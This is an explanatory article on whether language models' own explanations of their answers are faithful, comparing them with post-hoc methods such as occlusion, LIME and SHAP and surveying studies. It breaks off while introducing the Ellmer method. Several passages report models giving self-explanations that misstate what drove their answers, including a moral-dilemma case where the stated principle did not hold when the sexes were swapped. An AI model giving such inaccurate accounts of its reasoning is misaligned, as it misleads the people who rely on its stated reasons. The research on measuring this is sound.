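# Combining a language model's own explanations with post-hoc analysis: methods and evidence

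## What are self-explanations and post-hoc explanations, and what makes one faithful?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. People use these models to answer questions, sort documents and support decisions, and a model will also give a reason for its answer when asked. A *self-explanation* is a model's account of its own answer. In *post-hoc analysis*, a separate procedure makes deliberate changes to the input, called *perturbations*, after the model has answered. It then queries the model again and infers from the new outputs what the answer depended on. A *hybrid explanation* combines the two, so that each affects the result.

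The difference matters in practice. US law requires a creditor who rejects a loan application to give the applicant the "principal reasons", and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, interpret the rules as requiring reasons that match the real basis of the decision. A bank that used a language model to make the decision could immediately get a polished paragraph of reasons from it, but even a careful reading of that paragraph would not show whether the decision was based on those reasons.

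A very small case shows how both kinds of explanation work. Take a film review of three words, "Slow but superb", and a language model that labels reviews positive or negative. Every number given for this review is invented. The model's probability for "positive" depends as follows on which words it receives:

| Text given to the model | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Slow but superb | 0.80 |
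| but superb | 0.90 |
| Slow superb | 0.70 |
| Slow but | 0.35 |
| superb | 0.95 |
| but | 0.50 |
| Slow | 0.20 |
| (no text) | 0.50 |

Deleting "superb" lowers the probability of a positive label from 0.80 to 0.35 and turns the label negative. The word "but" raises the probability when "slow" is present, because it reduces the effect of "slow". Otherwise, it has no effect or lowers the probability slightly.

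### The forms of self-explanation

The simplest self-explanation is a list of the words that mattered most, which for the invented review is just "superb". A fuller version gives every word a score. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for both kinds of explanation on film reviews. In one prompt they asked for an importance score between −1 and 1 for each word and punctuation mark, and in another for only the top words, roughly one for every five in the sentence. The scores for the invented review might be −0.5 for "slow", 0.0 for "but" and 0.9 for "superb". In a variant that *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls redaction, the model copies the input and blanks out the important words, which would leave "Slow but" and a gap.

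A *counterfactual explanation* is an edited version of the input that supposedly changes the model's answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had models edit an input as little as possible to flip their own prediction. For the film review, "Slow but mediocre" would be a natural attempt. A *rationale* is an explanation in free text, such as "The reviewer concedes that the film is slow, but the verdict is that it is superb."

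Of these forms, only the rationale is unique to self-explanation. Post-hoc methods also produce scores and counterfactuals. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compares self-explanations with several such methods on the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. One of them, CERTA, looks for the attributes whose change is most likely to flip the decision. The two kinds of explanation differ in where they come from.

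Some forms are easier to check than others. A word list or a counterfactual amounts to a prediction about the model's behaviour, which we can test by running the model again. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, call this a self-consistency check. For the counterfactual "Slow but mediocre", we give the model that text as a fresh review and see whether the label changes. The share of counterfactuals that change the answer is their *validity*, and higher is better. A rationale is harder to check because somebody has to decide which edit to the review would test it. "The reviewer concedes", for example, refers to a relation between two halves of a sentence.

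### Explaining before or after the answer

A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and everything already written affects what comes next. An explanation written before the answer can therefore influence it, as in *chain of thought*, where the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. But it may not, because the model might have given the same answer anyway. An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it and can at best accurately reconstruct how the model reached it.

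Huang and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from a standard collection of film reviews, asking for the label either before or after the explanation. When asked only for a label and a confidence, ChatGPT labelled 92% correctly. When the prompt also required a score for every word, accuracy was 88% with the label first and 85% with the scores first. When it required the top words instead of scores, accuracy was 83% with the label first and 80% with the words first. Each three-point gap is a difference of only three sentences, so the comparison between orders is weak. The drop from 92% deserves more attention because it appears even when the label comes first, when the model has read the instruction to explain but has not yet written an explanation. Huang and colleagues conclude that a model under two different prompts is in effect two different models, and that a fair comparison must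 run the post-hoc method under the same prompt as the self-explanation.

### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Work on hybrids often uses three post-hoc methods. Each gives every word an *attribution score*, a number for how much that word contributed to the output, and requires only the ability to query the model. We write $f(x)$ for the model's probability of the label being explained. When a commercial model does not return its probabilities, researchers have to use a substitute. Huang and colleagues used the confidence that ChatGPT wrote in its reply.

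Occlusion deletes one word at a time and records the drop:

$$a(w) = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } w)$$

For this review, occlusion gives "superb" a score of 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45, "but" 0.10 and "slow" −0.10. A review of $d$ words needs $d+1$ queries, so this one needs four. Occlusion's weakness is that it measures each word's effect only when all the other words are present. Adding "slow" to an empty text lowers the probability by 0.30, but adding it to "but superb" lowers it by only 0.10, and occlusion measures only the second effect.

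LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deletes several words at once. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Represent the review as a row of ones and zeros, one per word, where 1 means the word is present.
2. Draw many random versions with some of the words deleted, and query the model on each.
3. Weight each version by its closeness to the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with few words in it, that imitates the real model on these weighted versions. Its coefficients are the attribution scores.

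The simple model is a *surrogate model*, and LIME chooses the surrogate $g$ that minimises

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ is a version of the review, $z'$ is its row of ones and zeros, and $G$ is the set of allowed surrogates. The weight is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ measures distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of words that may have a coefficient.

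A three-word review has only eight versions, so there is no need to sample. Suppose the weight halves with each deleted word and there is no cap. The best linear fit then gives "superb" a score of 0.45, "slow" −0.17 and "but" 0.07. These scores come from a surrogate that is slightly off even for the complete review it is meant to explain, predicting 0.78 when the model's actual output is 0.80.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, removes that discrepancy with an idea from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a joint payoff among players. Let $N$ be the set of $d$ words and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present. The score of word $i$ is

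$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The Shapley value of word $i$ is the average change in the probability when that word is added, taken over all orders in which the words can be added one by one. If "slow" is added first (one order in three), the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.20, a change of −0.30. The change is −0.15 if "slow" is added after "but" alone (one in six), −0.25 if it is added after "superb" alone (one in six), and −0.10 if it is added last (one in three). The weighted average is −0.20. The same calculation gives 0.05 for "but" and 0.45 for "superb".

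| Method | slow | but | superb | Sum | Queries for $d$ words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | $d+1$ |
| LIME, as fitted above | −0.17 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.35 | as many as the user samples |
| Exact Shapley | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.30 | $2^d$ |

Only the Shapley scores add up to 0.30, the distance between the model's output on an empty text (0.50) and on the review (0.80). Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of word scores, the Shapley value alone combines it with two further requirements: a feature absent from the input gets no credit, and a word's score never falls when the model changes so that the word contributes more. They also showed that a LIME-style regression returns exactly the Shapley values if it drops the penalty $\Omega$ and uses the weight

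$$\pi(z') = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of words left. This version, Kernel SHAP, can work from a sample of deletions. The weights are far from LIME's. In an 18-word review a version with a single word left weighs about 0.06 and one with nine words left about 0.000004, so nearly empty and nearly complete texts count most.

Even with the uniqueness proof, the scores depend on an assumption about what it means for a word to be absent. Lundberg and Lee average the model's output over what the missing features might have been. The table above is based on deleting words, which is the usual practice with text. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use a model that multiplies two inputs to show how much this choice can change the scores. For the same output, the credit splits evenly or goes entirely to one input, depending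 on the starting point of the comparison, and both answers are correct for the question they address.

Post-hoc methods can also require many queries to the model. The sentences that Huang and colleagues used averaged about 18 words. For a sentence of that length, occlusion takes 19 queries and the exact Shapley value takes 262,144. The standard LIME software draws 5,000 samples, which is manageable for a small classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) on a laptop in under three seconds. For ChatGPT, Huang and colleagues cut the number of samples to ten per token, an average of 183 per explanation, and each explanation still took about 20 minutes. A self-explanation arrives in the same reply as the answer, so it needs no further queries. Several hybrid methods are designed to take advantage of this difference.

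### Faithful, plausible, predictive, useful

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's answer depended on. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing the two. As a worst case, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing explanation that misstates how the model reached it. They argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

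Better decisions by users do not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when it highlights content words and would perform better, even though the highlights would not reflect how the model worked. They also expect every explanation to fail in some cases because explanations simplify, so they want faithfulness measured by degree.

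For the film review, a list containing only "superb" is plausible and, according to the table of probabilities, mostly faithful. A factor that influenced the answer but is missing from the self-explanation is an *omission*. Here the omission is "but", which also affected the output, though it is a minor one. If the review had included a famous director's name and the name had influenced the model's answer, the same one-word list would have looked just as convincing.

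*Simulatability* is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to other inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested it with people and found that their ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them. In a counterfactual test, the observer sees a film review, the model's label for it and an explanation, then guesses how the model will label a changed review, such as "Superb but slow". Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, split success into precision, which is whether the observer's guesses match the model's answers, and generality, which is how far the explanation applies beyond the original input. For example, "'Superb' decided it" has limited generality because it doesn't help with reviews that lack the word. A fair test also has observers guess without the explanation, as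 in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), because they can often guess a film review's label unaided.

*Actionability* is how far an explanation helps someone make a better decision, such as correcting an error or contesting an outcome. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, grade it by how precisely research specifies the action and how well evidence supports the action's value. For example, a developer who learns that the model discounts "slow" mainly when "but" follows could add training reviews that make the same concession in other words, then measure whether errors fall. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, think that self-explanations may be more valuable for helping people act than as records of how a model works. They add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation,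 so faithfulness still has to be checked.

### Putting a number on faithfulness

Most faithfulness scores assume that if an explanation identifies the words that mattered, removing those words should change the output and keeping only those words should preserve it. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, turns this assumption into two measures. Let $r$ be the words the explanation selects.

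$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } r) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r \text{ alone})$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. For "superb", comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45 and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15. The negative sufficiency means that the model is more confident when given only that word than when given the whole review. An explanation that selected "slow" would have a comprehensiveness of −0.10 and a sufficiency of 0.60, both of which are bad scores.

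The two measures can still disagree. Selecting "but" together with "superb" raises comprehensiveness to 0.60, which is better, but also raises sufficiency to −0.10, which is worse. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity. Infidelity is calculated by perturbing the review many times, predicting each change in output as the sum of the deleted words' scores, and averaging the squared errors; lower is better. Which explanation counts as more faithful depends on the perturbations chosen. If each deletes one word, occlusion gets a perfect 0 by construction and the Shapley scores get 0.004. If each deletes two words, the Shapley scores stay at 0.004 and occlusion rises to 0.009.

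Scores for every word also rank the words, and a feature-removal curve tests that ranking. The curve plots the probability as words are deleted one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest. For the Shapley scores, the order is "superb", "but", "slow", and the probability starts at 0.80, then changes to 0.35, 0.20 and 0.50. With the share of deleted words on the horizontal axis and straight lines between the points, the area under this curve is 0.40. A smaller area is better, because deleting the most important words first makes the probability drop early. Deleting the words in the reverse order gives an area of 0.83.

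DeYoung and colleagues report a related quantity, the area *over* the perturbation curve, where higher is better. It is the average drop in probability after deletions of several sizes, counting the untouched text as a drop of zero. They delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. For the review, deleting one word and then two gives (0 + 0.45 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.35. Papers use both conventions, so it is worth checking whether high or low is better before reading any table of results.

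### Three ways to join the components

Scoring a self-explanation with these measures is not a hybrid method, because it leaves the explanation unchanged. Using a language model to put another classifier's SHAP scores into readable sentences is not one either, because the language model is not explaining its own answer. Hybrid methods fall into three groups, according to what passes between their components.

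**The model's stated reasons direct the tests.** When the model names "superb", the post-hoc method tests that word instead of every word. This saves almost no queries in a three-word review but could save most of them in a long document. The self-explanation only has to be a good guess, because the perturbation results override it for whatever they test. However, a factor that the model never mentions may never be tested.

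**Some tests change the model's stated reasons.** Suppose the model has written that the praise outweighs the complaint about pace. An experimenter can delete that reason, reverse it or change its strength, then have the model label the review again with the edited explanation and record how the probability changes. This method can test reasons that don't correspond to any single word of the input. It measures how a reason affects the answer when the model is given that reason, which may differ from how the reason affected the original answer.

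**Test results can be used to revise the explanation or the model.** For example, if occlusion shows that "but" contributed 0.10 and the model's rationale left it out, researchers can give the model the scores in a second prompt and ask for a corrected rationale. Alternatively, they can train the model until its stated reasons agree with its measured behaviour. The two may then agree because the explanation now describes the old behaviour or because the behaviour has changed to fit the explanation. A corrected rationale may just repeat the scores in the prompt, which would make it only as faithful as the analysis that produced them.

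## What does each kind of explanation get right by itself, and do the two agree?

Researchers have compared self-explanations with post-hoc analysis since 2023, mostly on lists of important words, and their results conflict. Combining the two makes the most sense if self-explanations are better than chance, so that researchers can use them to choose tests, but less faithful than post-hoc analysis, so that the extra queries are worth running.

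### The first comparisons

Huang and colleagues scored ChatGPT's self-explanations against occlusion and LIME on their 100 film reviews. Besides comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they counted how often the label flips when the top word goes, and what share of the words must go, most important first, before it flips. These are the results for the prompt that asks for the label first:

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Flips after deleting the top word (higher is better) | Share deleted before a flip (lower is better) |
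|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% | 0.56 |
| Self-explanation | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% | 0.56 |

The self-explanations did as well as LIME on two measures and slightly worse on the others. Occlusion did best only on flips, where it has a built-in advantage because its top word is by definition the one whose deletion lowers the model's confidence most. On a fifth measure, a rank correlation, every method scored close to zero.

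Yet the explanations from every pair of methods disagreed strongly, including those from occlusion and LIME. With older classifiers, methods that disagreed had usually also differed in faithfulness, so Huang and colleagues suggest that either all three methods miss some better explanation or the measures cannot distinguish good explanations from bad ones. They have some evidence for the second possibility. Deleting one word from a sentence hardly changed ChatGPT's stated confidence, and its importance scores took only a few round values. An 18-word sentence had on average 2.7 distinct scores when the explanation came first and 5.7 when it came second, so random tie-breaking determined much of the ranking. The methods may therefore have scored "on a par" only because the measures were too coarse to separate them.

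Madsen and colleagues tested explanations without using confidence scores. They asked a model which words it needed to classify a text, replaced those words with a redaction marker, and gave the redacted text to the model in a new session where "unknown" was an allowed answer. The explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the text. They ran this check, and equivalent checks for redaction and counterfactual explanations, on versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral across four tasks.

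Madsen and colleagues found that no form of self-explanation was reliable across all models and tasks. On film reviews, counterfactuals did best for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redactions for the larger Falcon model. The largest Llama 2 model gave faithful word lists on only two of the four tasks. Rewording the prompts changed little for that model, so the original wording is unlikely to explain the failures. But they didn't run any post-hoc method through the same checks, so their results don't show whether one would have done better.

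### Later comparisons and why they conflict

Post-hoc analysis can also use the model's internals instead of perturbing its input. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared self-explanations with three such methods. The first uses attention weights, which govern how much the model draws on each word. The second, saliency, uses gradients, which measure how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in a word's internal representation. The third, Input×Gradient, multiplies that gradient by the representation. The tasks were to decide whether one sentence entails or contradicts another (e-SNLI) and to guess a medical profession from a short biography (MedicalBios).

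Fayyaz and colleagues' first attempt to measure faithfulness failed. Without training on e-SNLI, the open models' accuracy was close to chance, and masking every word of the sentence pair changed Mistral's label in only 2.3% of cases and Llama 2's in 0.3%, so no word list could have passed the test. When they masked the instructions too, the label changed in up to 100% of cases, so the models had been responding mainly to the instructions. They then fine-tuned the models, training them further on each task, and repeated the test. The table shows how often the label changed when they masked as many words as human annotators had marked.

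| Source of the masked words | e-SNLI: Mistral | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | MedicalBios: Mistral | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 48.0% | 61.0% | 48.7% | 20.4% | 11.5% | 5.4% |
| Saliency | 52.7% | 54.7% | 55.0% | 14.2% | 17.7% | 14.3% |
| Input×Gradient | 45.3% | 53.3% | 56.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 15.2% |
| Self-explanation (short prompt) | 40.3% | 55.0% | 50.7% | 19.5% | 17.7% | 16.1% |
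| Human annotators | 49.7% | 60.0% | 62.0% | 21.2% | 24.8% | 24.1% |
| Random words | 32.7% | 45.0% | 36.7% | 9.7% | 8.0% | 6.3% |

Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that attribution is generally more faithful than self-explanation. The best attribution method beats the self-explanation in all of the six columns but one, Llama 3 on the biographies. But no single method beats it in more than three, and for Llama 3 on the biographies attention does worse than random words. The human row is more surprising, because people who marked the words that justify the correct label, knowing nothing about the model, found words that mattered more to its prediction than those it named itself.

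The self-explanations did resemble human choices more closely. On the biographies, before fine-tuning, Llama 3's best word lists had an F1 score of 59 against the human annotations, compared with 39 for the best attribution method and 22 for random words. (F1 combines the share of chosen words that are right with the share of right words that are chosen.)

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, also found self-explanations closer to human judgement, but no general difference in faithfulness. Their post-hoc method was layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces credit for the model's output back through the network, layer by layer, to the input. They tested four open models on film reviews in English, Danish and Italian and on news reports of forced labour, then masked the selected words and measured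 the change in the probability of the correct answer. Which explanation did better depended on the model and the task. Masking the words chosen by relevance propagation often had little effect, and they found that the highest-scoring words usually belonged to the task instructions. As in Fayyaz and colleagues' study, much of what the model responded to was outside the text that a self-explanation was supposed to quote.

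The clearest result in favour of post-hoc analysis comes from summarisation. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, had to solve two problems that do not arise with short reviews: the output is a text and not a probability, and the input may be a whole article. Their framework, MExGen, works as follows:

1. Split the article into sentences.
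2. Drop sentences and query the model on what remains.
3. Turn each result into a number with a *scalarizer*. If the model reveals its probabilities, this is the average log probability of the original summary $y^o$, which has $\ell$ tokens:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p\,(y^o_t \mid y^o_{<t},\, x)$$

If the model returns only text, the scalarizer measures how well the new summary matches the original.

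4. Compute a score for each sentence. The simplest option is leave-one-out, which is occlusion applied to larger units. The alternatives are C-LIME, which uses only about five or ten perturbations per unit and drops few units at once, and L-SHAP, which perturbs only a unit's neighbours.
5. Split the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words and repeat.

For an article of 30 sentences with 20 words each, leave-one-out on every word takes 601 queries. Scoring the sentences first and splitting only the top three takes fewer than 120.

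To get the self-explanation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues numbered the units and asked the model to rank them. They then removed units in ranked order, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change. A larger area is better because it means the removals caused a larger change.

| Dataset and model | Scalarizer | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | Self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
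| XSUM, Granite 3.3 | Probability | 18.9 | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| XSUM, Granite 3.3 | Text only | 15.4 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| XSUM, DeepSeek-V3 | Text only | 12.7 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Granite 3.3 | Probability | 17.3 | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Granite 3.3 | Text only | 11.9 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DeepSeek-V3 | Text only | 14.1 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

MExGen matches or beats the model's self-explanation in every comparison, but the test favours MExGen. The test removes units and applies a scalarizer, and MExGen built its ranking in the same way, with the same scalarizer. The model had to predict those effects from one reading. The table therefore shows that measured deletion effects predict further deletion effects better than the model's own ranking does. This is a narrower result than showing that MExGen is more faithful in general.

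The metric, the model and the task all contribute to the conflict, and the largest shift that these studies let us isolate comes from the metric. For Granite on XSUM, changing only the metric's scalarizer cuts C-LIME's lead from 99% to 24%. With the text-only scalarizer, switching from Granite to DeepSeek-V3 cuts the lead only from 24% to 21% on XSUM, but from 34% to 4% on CNN/Daily Mail. As for the task, Fayyaz and colleagues found an advantage for attribution on sentence pairs that largely disappears on biographies. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* reports a similar trade-off in database matching, where post-hoc explanations are more reliable than the weakly faithful self-explanations but take more computation.

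### How far the two agree

Two explanations can score equally well and still highlight different words. Brandl and Eberle used Cohen's kappa to measure the overlap, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. On the English film reviews, kappa between self-explanations and human annotations was 0.53 to 0.60 for three of the four models. Kappa between self-explanations and relevance propagation was mostly around zero.

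AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, also found low agreement, using financial data. They had four open models predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring licences from tables of figures. They asked each model whether a given feature has a positive, neutral or negative impact, and compared the reply with the direction found by SHAP. Average agreement ranged from 25% to 57%, where guessing would give 33%. However, the prompt gave only the feature's name and asked about its impact on "the classification task", so a model could answer correctly about finance and still be wrong about its own behaviour. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models reacted to words such as "profit" in the feature names.

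Fragkathoulas and Chlapanis (2024), in *Local Explanations and Self-Explanations for Assessing Faithfulness in black-box LLMs*, used a score to compare the two kinds of explanation. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with a Wikipedia passage and asked for an answer and the keywords that had helped. Their post-hoc method modifies leave-one-out so that the number of queries does not grow with the length of the passage, and they report 16 queries per question. The method first splits the passage into three parts and keeps any part that is enough by itself for a correct answer. It then divides each of those parts into five groups of words and masks one group at a time. A group is necessary if masking it makes the answer wrong.

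Half of the faithfulness score depends on whether at least one keyword lies in a sufficient part, and the other half is the share of necessary groups that contain a keyword. On the 62 questions for which the method worked with both models, GPT-4o scored 0.691 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.653. The first half is easy to get, since one keyword in the correct third of the passage is enough, and there is no score for randomly chosen keywords to compare with. The study also takes the leave-one-out result as the standard without testing it, so it cannot show that self-explanations are less faithful than numerical attributions, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite it for that claim.

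A rationale is harder to compare with attribution scores than a word list is. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) addresses this with a measure called CC-SHAP. It computes Shapley values once for the words of the answer and once for the words of the rationale, then checks whether the same parts of the input influenced both. Let $\phi_j^t$ be the contribution of input word $j$ to output word $t$, and let $T$ be the number of output words.

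$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|} \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} r_j^t \qquad \text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j c_j^{P}\, c_j^{E}}{\lVert c^{P}\rVert\,\lVert c^{E}\rVert}$$

The first step turns contributions into shares, the second averages the shares over the output, and the third computes the cosine similarity between the averaged shares for the answer ($P$) and for the explanation ($E$). The result lies between −1 and 1.

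For "Slow but superb", the Shapley values −0.20, 0.05 and 0.45 become shares of −0.29, 0.07 and 0.64. If the shares for a rationale are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60, CC-SHAP is 0.64. Nearly all of the shortfall from 1 comes from "slow", which counted against the positive label but made the rationale more likely. A weakness of the measure is that an accurate account of opposing evidence can lower the score. A rationale that correctly reports "slow" as a point against the film has to mention it, and the presence of "slow" in the review makes that mention more likely.

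Parcalabescu and Frank applied CC-SHAP and existing faithfulness tests to 11 open models and five tasks. Chat-tuned models usually had higher CC-SHAP scores than their base versions. On e-SNLI, for example, Mistral's score for explanations written after the answer rose from −0.08 to 0.18 with chat tuning. Scores were low throughout, and the highest in their main results was 0.35, for the chain of thought of GPT-2, by far the weakest model in the set. The existing tests gave conflicting results. For the same Llama 2 model on e-SNLI, the share of explanations rated faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test.

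They argue that all of these tests, including their own, measure *self-consistency* (whether a model's outputs fit together) rather than faithfulness. On this view, self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answer by one internal process and a matching explanation by another. CC-SHAP at least compares what drives the two outputs, not only the outputs themselves, but it is slow, at about four minutes per example. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) replaces SHAP with a LIME-based version that needs less compute, and extends the comparison from about a hundred examples to tens of thousands.

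### Whether a model has access to its own reasons

Researchers also disagree about whether a model could know why it gave an answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that it could not. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and predicts a plausible continuation, as it did for the answer. The explanation cannot reflect facts about the first run, such as its activations and parameters, unless those facts are available to the second. Sarkar argues that asking for both in one prompt does not help, because the explanation is still not grounded in the mechanism that produced the answer. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they are meant to explain, and gives the example of a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real and was told that it was.

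Madsen and colleagues make a conceptual argument with no new experiment, and their conclusion is conditional. They point out that the same weights produce both the answer and the explanation, so the model could in principle access or simulate its own behaviour. They add that a model that imitates people well enough, both in classifying and in explaining, would give explanations that match its behaviour without any self-knowledge.

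Sarkar also applies the standard inconsistently. The paper counts LIME and SHAP as real explanations of the mechanism, yet both can work from inputs and outputs alone. If a correct account of how the output depends on the input is enough for LIME, it should be enough for a self-explanation. Whether a model can give such an account is an empirical question.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model judged cases such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first model's answer to a similar real case that differed in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers, where $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions:

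$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

The normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of prediction errors that explanations remove. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, for instance, the NSG is 33%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, it ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model.

Any sensible explanation might produce this gain, regardless of its source. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell in every family, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. It fell by 1.7 points even for the Gemma 3 models, which have no hidden reasoning trace to draw on. This is evidence that a model's explanation contains something specific to that model, which Sarkar's argument does not account for.

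A model's own explanations have only a small advantage over borrowed ones. For GPT-5 models, borrowed explanations gave a gain of 31.7%, compared with 35.9% for the models' own, and in the other families they kept over 90% of the gain. Self-explanations appear to be useful mostly because they contain general knowledge about which features matter for a task. That would also explain why human annotators did so well in the masking tests.

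Mayne and colleagues go further and conclude that self-explanations carry information that "external explanation methods cannot replicate", but their experiment does not support this. The other models in their comparison never queried the model being explained, and the comparison did not include LIME, SHAP or MExGen, which do.

Between 5% and 15% of the self-explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes reversed, it chose to swerve. The gain was smallest on moral dilemmas, at 6%, and largest on diabetes diagnosis, at 43%.

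Some apparent unfaithfulness is randomness in the model's answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that faithfulness tests treat a single run as conclusive, although a model may answer the same question differently next time. Mayne and colleagues estimated this effect by sampling two models repeatedly. A predictor that always knew the most likely answer would reach a gain of only 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were 36% and 35%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall from 100%.

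### What each could add to a hybrid

A self-explanation is usually much better than a random guess, which is good enough for choosing what to test. It can name a principle or a relation between features, whereas a deletion method returns scores for pieces of text, and it helps predict the model's answers to new cases. Its typical error is to name what should have affected the answer, whether or not it did. Post-hoc analysis measures the effects of factors, including those the model left out and, if the method covers the whole prompt, the instructions. Its results hold for the perturbations tested and may not extend to others. These strengths are largely complementary, but the studies above measured the two kinds of explanation separately, and none shows that combining them works better than using the better one alone.

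The two explanations can agree and still both miss something that influenced the model. For example, a longer film review might mention a famous director twice, and either mention might be enough to tip the model's label to positive. Occlusion deletes one mention at a time, which doesn't change the label, so it ranks "superb" first instead. The model's own explanation also cites "superb", because that is the kind of word that makes a review positive. Deleting both mentions together would reveal the director's influence, but someone would have to suspect it first.

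## Can a model's own explanation make perturbation tests cheaper?

A post-hoc method can use a model's stated reasons to guide its perturbation tests, skipping the parts of the input that the model did not name. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* presents Ellmer, a hybrid method of this kind for matching database records, such as product listings from two shops.

Post-hoc methods for entity resolution existed before language models were used for the task. *CERTEM* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2022), for example, demonstrated how one such method, CERTA, helps developers debug deep-learning systems that match records. These methods also work on language models, but each perturbed pair of records requires another call to the model.

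### How Ellmer chooses what to test

Ellmer restricts the search of an existing post-hoc method to a shortlist. The team that developed it tried three such methods:

- LEMON masks or replaces parts of the records and fits a linear surrogate, much as LIME does. It produces attribution scores.
- MINUN edits one record towards the other by inserting, deleting and replacing words, and looks for the shortest series of edits that flips the answer. It produces counterfactual explanations.
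- CERTA copies values from a third record into one of the two. It produces both attribution scores and counterfactuals.

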